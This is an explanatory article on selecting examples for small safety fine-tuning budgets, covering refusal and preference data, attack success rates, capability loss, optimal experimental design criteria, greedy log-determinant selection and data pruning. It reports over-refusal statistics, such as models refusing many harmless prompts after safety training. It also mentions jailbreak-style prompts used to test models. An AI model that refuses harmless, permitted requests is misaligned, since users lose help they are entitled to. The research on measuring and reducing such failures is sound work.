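# Choosing which examples to spend a small safety fine-tuning budget on

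## What a small safety fine-tuning budget buys

Safety fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model to reduce unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for a crime or repeating private information. The developer supplies examples, and training adjusts the model so that its output becomes more like them. A large AI company can do this with big datasets and paid annotators. A university group or a small firm adapting an open model may be able to afford only fifty examples, or a thousand, so it has to choose which ones to use. Some examples reduce unwanted behaviour far more than others, and some make the model worse at things it did well before.

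The budget is the number of examples a developer can write, label, or train on, whichever limit is lowest. The developer usually picks from a candidate pool, a larger existing collection. Any selection method should be compared with the random baseline, a subset of the same size drawn at random from the same pool. Random selection takes no effort, and it is harder to beat than one might expect.

### What training on an example does

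A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Fine-tuning on a prompt and an answer raises the probability of each token of that answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, write the standard quantity that training pushes down as

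$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log Q_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1},\,p_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $p_i$ for the prompt of example $i$, $y_{i,t}$ for token $t$ of its answer, and $Q_\theta$ for the probability the model gives that token. The example gradient is the direction and size of the change to the parameters that training on one example would cause. Two examples with nearly the same gradient teach the model nearly the same thing, while two with opposed gradients partly undo each other.

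Full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix $W_0$ becomes $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than the dimensions of $W_0$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 4, LoRA trains 32,768 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, rank 4 cut the saved file for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

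Choosing examples also requires a way to tell when two of them are alike. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists. A separate, smaller model often computes the embeddings, in which case they carry no information about the model being trained. Hidden states do carry such information, because they are the numbers inside that model at a given layer as it processes a text. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the hidden state at the last token of a prompt and its answer, at every layer, to tell refusals from compliant answers.

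### Three kinds of example

A refusal example pairs a harmful prompt with a safe answer. For example, if a user asks for a text message that will frighten an ex-wife into dropping a custody case, the answer declines, points out that a threat may be a crime, and suggests a mediator. Expert writing has traditionally been the bottleneck, and Lu and colleagues describe good human-written safe answers as expensive to gather. Models can now write passable ones cheaply. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini turn about 3,000 answers into refusals for roughly 70 cents and five hours of running time per version of the dataset. People who can check the answers are still scarce, especially in fields where only a specialist can tell a dangerous answer from a textbook one.

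Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Suppose the training data included this invented passage: "Marta Oyelaran, of 14 Quarry Lane, began treatment for epilepsy in 2019." The developer puts it in the forget set, the data to be unlearned, and puts ordinary biographies and medical articles in the retain set, which protects the rest of what the model has learned. Nobody has to write the passage, since it already exists. The tightest constraint is tolerance for side effects, because the model should lose the facts about this patient and keep what it has learned about epilepsy. Training compute is the next tightest, since the retain set adds computation to each run.

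A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. For example, a tenant asks how to get into their landlord's email to prove that the landlord lied about a deposit. One answer explains a password-reset trick. The other, which the label marks as better, declines and describes how to bring a small claim. The expense in preference data is human judgement, because every prompt needs several answers and someone has to compare them.

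*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) lists reinforcement learning as a third common route to safety training, alongside training on refusals and on preference pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and a judge scores them. This can take a lot of computation even with very few examples. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used only 30 prompts, but their method generated 90,000 answers during training, and a judge model had to grade each one.

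### Harm, over-refusal and capability loss

Attack success rate is the percentage of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer. A judge, usually another language model, decides which answers are harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks researchers to say what counts as a success, because an answer that does not refuse may still be useless to a criminal. It also asks them to say whether they count single answers or prompts with at least one harmful answer among several tries. The test prompts can also make the rate misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises a reported success rate of over 80% on political prompts, arguing that the prompts did not represent requests a model ought to refuse.

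The way missing answers are counted also affects the measured unsafe rate. Latif and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B, a small model trained for reasoning, on the AILuminate benchmark. It reached a final answer on only 63.8% of the prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the remaining prompts as safe would lower the rate to 11.7% without any change in the model.

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. The usual test is XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in wording or form, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples chosen from about 41,000. Two of the resulting models answered, on average, only 68.9% of harmless prompts of this kind.

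Capability loss is a fall in performance on tasks the safety training was not meant to change. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it, for reasoning, as a negative value of $J(\theta) - J(\theta_0)$, where $J$ is the score on reasoning tasks, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the parameters before and after safety training. The size of the loss varies widely. *Safety Tax* (2025), which gave the effect its popular name, reports drops of 15.16 and 14.64 points in reasoning accuracy after training on plain refusals. In the STAR-1 experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers rose from 45.4% to 93.3%, while its reasoning accuracy fell 3.0 points, from 60.4% to 57.4%.

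Part of this loss comes from the training method, not the choice of examples. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained reasoning models on refusals with rank-1 LoRA. The models' reasoning stayed close to its original level, while full fine-tuning on the same data damaged it. LoRA's advantage disappeared when they started from a model tuned to follow instructions. Two sets of examples are therefore comparable only under the same training method.

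A low attack success rate is also weak evidence on its own. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) measures both harmfulness and accuracy for SafeLoRA, a variant of LoRA meant to preserve safety. SafeLoRA reduced harm on Llama models but consistently lowered their accuracy, and on one Qwen model trained on science questions, both safety and accuracy got worse. Averages also hide coverage, which is the share of unwanted behaviour types on which the chosen examples improve the model. For example, a large gain on fraud can improve the average even if the model is no safer on self-harm.

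### A few hundred examples

Much of this work builds on a 2023 experiment. At the time, many open chat models had learned to follow instructions from data with almost no safety content. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested how much safety data would fix that. They drew 2,000 questions at random from a public collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5-turbo turned each question into an instruction, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide, and wrote a safe answer, usually a refusal. The researchers reviewed the answers by hand, then mixed 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these examples into 20,000 general instructions. They used the mixtures to train LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B with LoRA at rank 4.

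Without safety data, 44 of the first 50 answers that LLaMA 7B gave to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a substantial cut. Standard benchmarks hardly moved: with 2,000 safety examples, accuracy on the reading test BoolQ went from 77.16% to 77.09%, and on the common-sense test PIQA from 79.65% to 79.33%. (Neither test calls for long reasoning, which is where later work found the larger losses.)

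Over-refusal increased a lot. The model with 2,000 safety examples gave exaggerated refusals to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest. The test was small, but an effect that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training set had too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Another explanation is that refusals in the training data cause over-refusal, but a later test by Lu and colleagues contradicted it. They trained models to move away from harmful answers without using any refusals.

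Bianchi and colleagues also trained models on the original questions instead of the instructions. The subject matter was the same, but these models complied with harmful instructions more often. This smaller result matters more for selection than the headline one, because it shows that changing the grammatical form of the examples can make the same budget less effective.

Pham and colleagues later repeated the design with LLaMA 2 7B. They drew ten random subsets at each budget and tested on prompts disguised to get past a model's refusals. The harm score, which runs from 0 to 4, comes from a second set of prompts.

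| Safety examples, drawn at random | Attack success rate | Mean harm score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 58% | 2.37 |
| 50 | 50.7% | 2.16 |
| 100 | 38.7% | 1.84 |
| 150 | 27.4% | 1.48 |
| 250 | 14.4% | 0.95 |
| 350 | 10.5% | 0.75 |
| 500 | 8.7% | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 0.57 |

Going from 50 to 250 examples lowers attack success by 36 points, but going from 500 to 1,000 lowers it by less than 2, and over-refusal rises as the safety set grows. Careful selection can therefore help most in the low hundreds and below, where results also depend more on which examples happen to be drawn. The interval around the random average was ±3.7 points at 150 examples and ±0.9 at 1,000. In *DataRx*, Zhang and colleagues found random selection even less reliable when they mixed safety data into training for specific tasks. The same method helped a great deal, did little or made the model less safe, depending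 on the dataset, model and task.

Adding more examples can help much less than using the right ones. Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model mentioned above on SafeChain, an earlier safety dataset. The model gave 67.1% safe answers after training on a random 1,000 examples and 70.6% after training on all 40,000, a gain of only 3.5 points from forty times the data. Training on their own 1,000 examples gave 93.3%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the two datasets also differ in how their answers were written.

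The smallest budgets in recent work look promising. Latif and colleagues fine-tuned VibeThinker-3B on 30 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, which lowered its unsafe rate from 15.4% to 9.9% and its accuracy on a mathematics test from 93.0% to 92.5%. In each round, their method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores each copy's answers, and shifts the parameters towards the copies that did best. The result comes from one training run on one model, and they did not test separately for over-refusal.

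### Choosing a subset as an optimisation problem

Let $D$ be the candidate pool, $S$ the chosen subset, $k$ the budget, and $\theta_S$ the parameters after training on $S$. The developer wants

$$\min_{S \subseteq D,\; |S| \le k} \; H(\theta_S) + \lambda\, C(\theta_S), \qquad C(\theta_S) = J(\theta_0) - J(\theta_S)$$

$H$ is expected harm, the chance that the trained model gives a harmful answer to a harmful prompt of the kind it will receive in use. Attack success rate estimates $H$. $C$ is capability loss, and its weight $\lambda$ is a value judgement. If $\lambda = 2$, one lost point of accuracy counts as much as two points of attack success. If $\lambda = 0$, a model that refuses everything is optimal. Over-refusal can be counted in $C$, by including harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones among the tasks that $J$ scores, or as a separate term with its own weight.

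*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering a model's safety with a single example. It sets up nearly the same problem over a pool of 256 refusals. Each candidate gets a 1 if it is selected and a 0 if it is not, and the values must add up to the budget. The harm term measures how far the repaired model's answers to harmful prompts are from those of the original safe model. A second term measures how far its answers on ordinary tasks are from those of the fine-tuned model.

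Solving this problem by trying every subset is impractical for all but small pools, because finding $H(\theta_S)$ for even one subset means training a model and testing it. A pool of 20 examples contains 15,504 subsets of five. At one minute per training run, trying them all would take nearly eleven days. A pool of 256 contains about $2.8 \times 10^{17}$ subsets of ten, which would take about 530 billion years at the same rate.

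The developer also cannot score each example separately and keep the best $k$, because two near-identical refusals about burglary may each be valuable alone, but the second adds almost nothing once the first is included. The measurements are also noisy. When Latif and colleagues tested the same trained model twice under the same recorded settings, its unsafe rate was 3.0 points above the untrained model's in one test and 5.5 points below it in the other, so they switched to eight answers per prompt. Practical methods therefore replace the training run with a score for the whole set that takes little compute, such as how varied its examples are or how many directions their gradients cover. Only an experiment against random draws can show whether a better score means a lower $H$.

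## How optimal design theory scores a set of examples

Optimal design theory is the branch of statistics that studies which measurements to take when each one costs money. It began with agricultural experiments in the early twentieth century, and most of its central ideas date from mid-century. A developer can use it to score a whole set of examples with little computation, and sets whose examples overlap score low. Its founders were solving a simpler problem than safety fine-tuning, and some of their assumptions fail for refusal examples.

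### The information matrix

The theory starts from a linear model. Each candidate example is a list of $p$ numbers, $x$, such as its embedding, and it has a label

$$y = x^\top\theta + \varepsilon$$

where $\theta$ holds $p$ unknown weights and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The label might be a specialist's rating of how dangerous a prompt is, in which case $\theta$ gives the weight of each feature in that rating. The developer buys labels for $k$ examples and estimates $\theta$ by least squares, which makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The estimate is

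$$\hat\theta = M^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i y_i, \qquad M = \sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i x_i^\top$$

$M$ is the information matrix. Substituting the model for $y_i$ gives the error of the estimate and its covariance:

$$\hat\theta - \theta = M^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i\varepsilon_i, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta) = \sigma^2 M^{-1}$$

For a new example $x$, the variance of the predicted label is $\sigma^2\, x^\top M^{-1} x$. Each chosen example adds information along its own direction in proportion to its squared length. If some direction is orthogonal to every chosen example, $M$ has no inverse and the chosen examples don't determine the weights along that direction.

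The labels do not appear in $M$, so the developer can score a set before paying for any labels. In *Extensions of the regret-minimization algorithm for optimal design*, Chen and Biros (2025) study the case where annotators label one batch and nobody can adjust the choice afterwards. They cite an image classifier trained on one labelled image per category and many unlabelled ones, whose accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending only on which images had labels.

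### Four criteria

Often neither of two matrices is clearly larger than the other, so the developer has to reduce $M$ to a single number. Statisticians use letters to name the usual ways of doing this.

| Criterion | The best set | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| D | maximises $\det M$ | leaving some combination of weights almost undetermined |
| A | minimises $\mathrm{tr}(M^{-1})/p$ | large errors in the individual weights, on average |
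| G | minimises the largest $x^\top M^{-1}x$ in the pool | one kind of example with very poor predictions |
| V | minimises the average $x^\top M^{-1}x$ over the pool | poor predictions on typical examples |

The plausible values of $\theta$ form an ellipsoid around the estimate, and a D-optimal design minimizes its volume, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det M}$. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) note in their survey *Optimal experimental design* that a D-optimal design stays optimal under any invertible linear change of the features. A-optimal designs don't generally have this property. This matters for embeddings because the scale of each number is an arbitrary result of training the embedding model.

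For safety work, G and V are closer to what the developer cares about. G suits a developer worried about leaving one kind of harm unguarded, and V suits one who cares about an average such as attack success rate. The developer can also compute V over the harmful prompts expected in use instead of over the pool. Chen and Biros show that in linear regression, the expected squared error on new examples is $\sigma^2$ times the V score, up to a factor that approaches 1 as the pool grows. They prove a looser version for logistic regression, which predicts categories, but that proof needs more examples than the model has parameters.

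All four criteria are hard to optimise exactly. *Near-Optimal Discrete Optimization for Experimental Design* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2017) contrasts them with the trace of $M$, which is easy to optimise. Taking the $k$ longest vectors maximises the trace, even if those vectors duplicate each other.

### An example with a budget of two

Suppose the embedding has two features, roughly "fraud" and "weapons", and the noise variance is 1. The pool contains a fraud prompt $(1, 0)$, a near-copy of it $(0.96, 0.28)$, and a weapons prompt $(0, 1)$, all vectors of length 1. The developer's budget covers two examples. The last row of the table adds a fourth candidate, an odd prompt at $(0, 3)$.

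| Chosen pair | $\det M$ | A score | Variance, new fraud prompt | Variance, new weapons prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and near-copy | 0.0784 | 12.76 | 1 | 24.5 |
| Near-copy and weapons | 0.9216 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Fraud and weapons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fraud and odd prompt | 9 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.11 |

With two features and two examples, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two vectors span. The fraud prompt and its near-copy span a thin one. The near-copy carries information about weapons only through its second feature, which is 0.28. To recover the weapons weight, the developer has to subtract the fraud part of the near-copy's label and divide the remainder by 0.28, which amplifies the noise. The variance of the estimated weight is $(1 + 0.96^2)/0.28^2$, or about 24.5. Replacing the near-copy with the weapons prompt reduces it to 1.

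The odd prompt could be a weapons request in a garbled mix of alphabets, with an embedding three times as long. Together with the fraud prompt it gives a determinant of 9, so it scores much higher than the ordinary weapons prompt. If the linear model is right, this is the correct choice, because the label at $(0, 3)$ would contain three times the weapons weight with the same amount of noise, and so would measure that weight more precisely. But there is no reason to expect garbling the text to triple the weapons weight's effect on the label, and the developer would have spent half the budget on a prompt that few users will ever send.

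Scaling every vector to length 1 turns the odd prompt into $(0, 1)$, the same as the ordinary weapons prompt. This removes outliers in length but not in direction. If a third feature appeared only in garbled text, a garbled prompt at $(0, 0, 1)$ would raise the score as much as an example of a new kind of harm. The determinant favors such outliers, whereas some methods for pruning unlearning data remove outliers. A developer who uses a determinant should therefore read the chosen examples before training on them.

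### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

D-optimality concerns the weights and G-optimality concerns the worst prediction, so one might expect them to favour different sets. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that they agree if the developer can split the budget into arbitrary fractions. A design is then a set of shares $\xi(x)$ that add up to 1, with

$$M(\xi) = \sum_x \xi(x)\,xx^\top, \qquad d(x;\xi) = x^\top M(\xi)^{-1}x$$

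The theorem states that three conditions are equivalent:

1. $\xi$ maximises $\det M(\xi)$.
2. $\xi$ minimises the largest value of $d(x;\xi)$.
3. The largest value of $d(x;\xi)$ is exactly $p$.

The proof uses the fact that the average of $d(x;\xi)$, weighted by the shares, is $\mathrm{tr}(M^{-1}M) = p$ for every design, so the largest value can never be below $p$. Moving a tiny share of the budget to an example $x$ changes $\log\det M$ at the rate $d(x;\xi) - p$. If the determinant is at its maximum, no such move can raise it, so $d(x;\xi) \le p$ everywhere and the largest value must equal $p$. Conversely, if the largest value equals $p$, no small move can improve the design, and because $\log\det$ is concave, the design is the best overall.

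Condition 3 gives a quick test of optimality. In the example with three unit-length prompts, spending half the budget on fraud and half on weapons makes $M$ half the identity matrix. Then $d(x;\xi) = 2 = p$ for all three prompts, so no other split of the budget among them does better on either criterion.

A real budget is a whole number of examples, so the shares have to be rounded. Kiefer and Wolfowitz warn that the exact optimum for a given number of examples depends on that number and differs between the two criteria. Rounding does little harm when the budget is large compared with the number of distinct examples in the design. For an embedding of $p$ numbers, Huan and colleagues give a lower limit of $p$ distinct examples and an upper limit of $p(p+1)/2$. When $p$ is 4,096, the upper limit is about 8.4 million, and a budget of 200 examples is far below even the lower limit.

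The theorem also requires every label to be equally noisy. When the noise varies, the two criteria agree only under very strict conditions, according to Wong's *On the equivalence of D and G-optimal designs in heteroscedastic models* (1995). Kiefer's *General Equivalence Theory for Optimum Designs (Approximate Theory)* gives a more general version that covers other criteria and allows for varying noise and costs. Pukelsheim's *Optimal Design of Experiments* (2006) devotes a chapter to the general theorem.

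### Greedy selection

When the budget is smaller than $p$, $M$ has no inverse and its determinant is zero for every possible set. The usual remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix. The regularised score of a set $S$ is

$$F(S) = \log\det\Big(\tau I + \sum_{i\in S}x_ix_i^\top\Big) - p\log\tau$$

where $\tau > 0$ and the last term makes the empty set score zero. In Bayesian terms, $\tau$ expresses how strongly the developer believes, before seeing any labels, that the weights are close to some starting value. The choice of $\tau$ affects which examples win. When it is very large, $F$ is approximately $\mathrm{tr}(M)/\tau$, and the longest vectors win regardless of overlap. A smaller $\tau$ gives more credit to new directions.

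Greedy selection begins with an empty set and repeatedly adds the example that raises $F$ the most. If $V$ is the regularised matrix for the examples chosen so far, the gain from adding $x$ is $\log(1 + x^\top V^{-1}x)$. Greedy selection therefore picks the example whose predicted label is most uncertain given the current set.

With $\tau = 1$, each of the three unit-length prompts has a first-round gain of $\log 2$, or 0.693. If the tie is broken by picking the fraud prompt, the near-copy's gain drops to 0.431, while the weapons prompt's gain stays at 0.693, so it is picked next. If the pool includes the odd prompt $(0, 3)$, that prompt is picked first, with a gain of 2.303, and the ordinary weapons prompt's gain drops to 0.095.

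The gain from an example never increases as the set grows, a property called submodularity. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978) showed in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I* that greedy selection reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the best possible score if the score is submodular, starts at zero and never falls when an example is added. Adding all $k$ examples from the best set to the current set would at least close the gap to the best score, so one of them must close at least $1/k$ of it. After $k$ rounds the remaining gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the original, which is less than $1/e$. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) showed in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* that no method with similar running time can guarantee more for submodular scores in general.

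The guarantee that greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the optimum does not rule out selecting near-duplicates. *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) applies this guarantee to the D-optimal score, measured as the gain over the empty set. On that scale, with $\tau = 1$, the fraud prompt and its near-copy score 1.124 and the best pair scores 1.386. The near-duplicate pair therefore satisfies the guarantee, at 81% of the optimum. Greedy selection avoids that pair here, but the guarantee does not ensure this. Allen-Zhu and colleagues offer a method that can get much closer to the optimum, but their theorem requires at least 45 examples per feature, or about 184,000 for an embedding of 4,096 numbers.

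### Adding capability loss

So far the score ignores the harm that an example might do to the model's other abilities. One way to include it is a cost constraint. Each example gets a cost $c_i$, such as the accuracy the model is expected to lose by training on it, and the total may not exceed a ceiling $b$:

$$\max_S F(S) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in S}c_i \le b$$

Huan and colleagues describe a modified greedy method that picks the example with the largest gain per unit of cost. Used alone, this method can fail. Suppose the fraud prompt and its near-copy cost 1 each, the weapons prompt costs 3, and the ceiling is 4. After the fraud prompt, the near-copy offers 0.431 per unit and the weapons prompt only 0.231, so the method takes the near-copy. That leaves 2 units, too few for the weapons prompt. Ordinary greedy selection, which ignores cost until the budget runs out, would have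 chosen the fraud and weapons prompts for exactly 4. Running both methods and keeping the better set always achieves at least $(1 - 1/e)/2$, about 32%, of the best score.

Alternatively, the developer can use a penalty and maximise $F(S) - \lambda\sum_{i\in S} c_i$. This resembles the trade-off between expected harm and capability loss in the previous section, but $\lambda$ is harder to set here because nobody knows how many points of attack success one unit of $F$ is worth. Adding an example can now lower the total, so the 63% guarantee no longer applies.

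Statisticians also use compound designs for experiments that serve two purposes. The developer computes two information matrices, $M_1$ and $M_2$, and maximises $(\det M_1)^{\alpha}(\det M_2)^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ sets their relative importance. For safety training, $M_1$ could cover the features of harmful prompts and $M_2$ those of ordinary tasks. This makes sense if the pool includes ordinary tasks paired with good answers, since these help preserve the model's existing behaviour. It would backfire if the pool contained only refusals, because a high $\det M_2$ would mean that the refusals strongly affect the features that ordinary tasks rely on.

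Both the constraint and the penalty treat capability loss as a sum over examples, which is doubtful. A refusal example that causes over-refusal when trained on alone may do no damage alongside a harmless prompt with similar wording. Measuring each example's capability loss $c_i$ directly also takes a lot of compute, since it requires a training run for each candidate.

### A test on language models

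*FisherSFT* (Deb, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2025) applies greedy log-determinant selection to supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training used for refusals. A language model's last layer turns a list of $d$ numbers representing the text so far into a probability for each possible next token. This layer is a logistic regression with one category per token, so design theory applies if everything before it stays fixed.

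The exact information matrix would be enormous. With $d$ around 1,000 and a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, it would have more than 100 million rows. Deb and colleagues replace the part that depends on the token probabilities with a constant, which leaves a $d \times d$ matrix:

$$V = I + \sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j} x_{ij}x_{ij}^\top$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the last-layer input at token $j$ of text $i$. The method then adds whole texts greedily. It saves time by storing old gains. Since gains can only shrink, a text whose stored gain is already below the best one found in the current round needs no recalculation.

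The constant ignores how certain the model already is of each token. A token the model is already certain of adds almost no information in the exact matrix but counts fully in the simplified one. The sum over tokens also favours long texts, because each extra token can only raise the determinant. A developer whose budget limits the number of examples may therefore end up with the longest refusals in the pool.

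In simulations with a 20-token vocabulary, where the true weights were known, FisherSFT matched with 1,000 sentences the lowest worst-case error that its best rival reached with 2,000. Deb and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on sentences selected from 10,000 lines of Shakespeare. GPT-4o then judged which of two models wrote more fluent Shakespearean text from the same opening phrases. The model trained on FisherSFT's selection beat the one trained on a random selection in 80% of comparisons with 100 training sentences, 56% with 200, 60% with 500, 59% with 1,000, 64% with 2,000 and 74% with 5,000.

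FisherSFT won at every budget, but with 100 opening phrases a win rate can move by about 10 points by chance. The result at 200 sentences is consistent with no advantage, and those at 500 and 1,000 are borderline. The jump from 56% to 80% at the smallest budget may also be partly due to an unlucky random draw. The accompanying theorem doesn't help at this scale, because it bounds the prediction error by a quantity that shrinks like $dL/\sqrt{n}$, where $L$ is the vocabulary size and $n$ the number of sentences. For a model with $d$ = 1,000 and $L$ = 100,000, that ratio doesn't fall to 1 until $n$ reaches $10^{16}$. Writing like Shakespeare is also very different from refusing to help with fraud, so the experiment supports the method for fine-tuning in general but doesn't test its value for safety.

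### Refusals and the known-label problem

Fine-tuning breaks the assumption of fixed features because it changes the hidden states the developer used to compute the score. FisherSFT chooses texts using the last-layer inputs of the model before fine-tuning, then trains all the parameters. Similarly, for nonlinear models, statisticians compute the information matrix at a best guess of the parameters. Huan and colleagues call this local design and warn that the result may depend sharply on the guess. With a few hundred examples and a small learning rate, the features may change little enough for this approximation to be tolerable.

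The score can also mislead when the assumed model is wrong. Consider a request for help killing a neighbour, at $(0, 1)$, and a question about killing a Python process, at $(0.28, 0.96)$. Their determinant is 0.0784, the same as for the two fraud prompts, so the score treats them as near-duplicates. But the language model should refuse one and answer the other, and training on both may be the best way to teach it the difference. The score doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the prompts' features, not the answers.

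The most serious mismatch is that design theory values an example for what its unknown label will reveal, whereas a developer who buys a refusal example for a burglary prompt already knows that the answer should be a refusal. Huan and colleagues define the expected information gain as the average reduction in uncertainty about the parameters once the result is known, and it is zero when the result does not depend on the parameters. Taken literally, the theory assigns a value of zero to every example whose label is known in advance.

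The example is valuable because it changes the model, and the linear model can describe that too. Let $\theta_0$ be the current weights and $\theta^*$ the weights that would produce the right behaviour. Suppose the developer trains on noiseless targets $x_i^\top\theta^*$, with a penalty of strength $\tau$ for moving away from $\theta_0$. After training, the error on a prompt $x$ is

$$x^\top(\hat\theta - \theta^*) = \tau\, x^\top(\tau I + M)^{-1}(\theta_0 - \theta^*)$$

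The regularised information matrix appears again, although there is no longer any noise or unknown label. It now measures how much of the needed weight change the training achieves. If $\tau = 1$ and both weights need to rise by one unit, training on the fraud prompt and its near-copy leaves 26% of the change undone for fraud and 86% for weapons, while training on the fraud and weapons prompts leaves 50% undone for each. This is a sound reason to prefer a spread-out set of refusals, even though the usual justification fails.

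The formula also contains $\theta_0 - \theta^*$, the gap between current and desired behaviour, which the determinant leaves out. If the model already refuses fraud, the fraud prompt has no effect on training, yet it still adds 0.693 to the score in the first greedy round. A developer who selects refusals by log-determinant alone can spend much of the budget on prompts the model already handles well. Testing the model on the pool first and dropping those prompts would remove the worst of this waste.

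### Why preference labels fit better

When an annotator compares two answers, nobody knows the result in advance, and two annotators may disagree. That is the kind of measurement the theory was made for. The standard model assumes that each answer has a hidden quality score, linear in its features, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, select comparisons by D-optimality under this model. If all annotators are equally reliable, the information matrix is, up to a constant,

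$$M = \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)\,z_iz_i^\top$$

where $z_i$ is the difference between the features of the two answers and $q_i$ is the probability that the annotator prefers the first. The weight $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.01 when one answer is 99% certain to win, so a nearly certain comparison provides only 4% as much information. At complete certainty the weight is zero, which is the known-label problem in another form.

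Liu and colleagues estimate the weights from the labels collected so far and update them after each round, because the weights depend on the unknown quality scores. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) drops the weights and chooses all comparisons in advance. This is simpler to organise, but the design is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) replaces the criterion with a trace criterion tied to the final model's performance.

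These methods still assume fixed features and a linear quality score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that if the features cannot express what people prefer, the estimated scores will be systematically wrong, and more labels of the same kind won't correct them. Even so, the weights suggest a sensible way to use annotators' time. It is much more worthwhile to pay someone to compare two partly helpful answers to a question about medication doses than to compare a clear refusal with step-by-step instructions for a poisoning, where everyone can predict the label.

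## How the best subset changes with the size of the budget

Data pruning means discarding part of a training set before training, ideally the examples the model would learn least from. Researchers developed it mainly to save computation on large image collections. A developer with a small safety budget prunes more heavily. Wang and colleagues, for example, kept 1,000 of about 41,000 safety examples, discarding nearly 98%. Pruning also suits refusals better than optimal design theory does, because it applies to examples whose labels are already known.

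Most pruning methods score each example by difficulty and keep the hardest, on the reasoning that a model learns little from examples it already gets right. This works when pruning keeps most of the data, but it can do much worse than random selection when pruning removes most of it.

### Easy examples when data is scarce

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, worked out why in a very simple setting. Their model is a perceptron, a classifier that answers yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum. The procedure has four steps:

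1. A "teacher" perceptron with fixed weights $T$ labels random inputs: $y = \mathrm{sign}(T\cdot x)$.
2. A "probe" student trains briefly on these examples and ends up with weights $J$.
3. Each example gets a margin, $m = y\,(J\cdot x)$. A large margin means that the example lies far on the correct side of the probe's boundary, so it is easy. A small margin means that it is hard.
4. The researchers keep some of the examples according to their margins, train a new student on those alone, and measure its error.

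The best subset depends on how many examples there are per model weight. When there are many, a student model trained on the hardest examples does better than one trained on a random subset of the same size. When there are few, it does worse than random, and the easiest examples are the better choice. Easy examples show roughly where the decision boundary is, while hard ones help to place it exactly and are of little use until the model has learned its rough position.

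The main version of this result is stated in terms of the size of the candidate pool, but a safety developer may well have a large pool and a small budget. An appendix covers this case by relating the best choice to the number of examples kept. When that number is small relative to the number of weights, keeping the hardest examples is worse than choosing at random, regardless of the pool. As the number grows, the best choice shifts gradually from easy examples to medium-difficulty ones to hard ones, so no single threshold separates small budgets from large ones.

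Keeping the hardest examples also requires an accurate difficulty score. If the probe's weights point 10 degrees away from the teacher's, pruning a large pool below 24% of its size doesn't help further. At 20 degrees, pruning stops helping at 46%.

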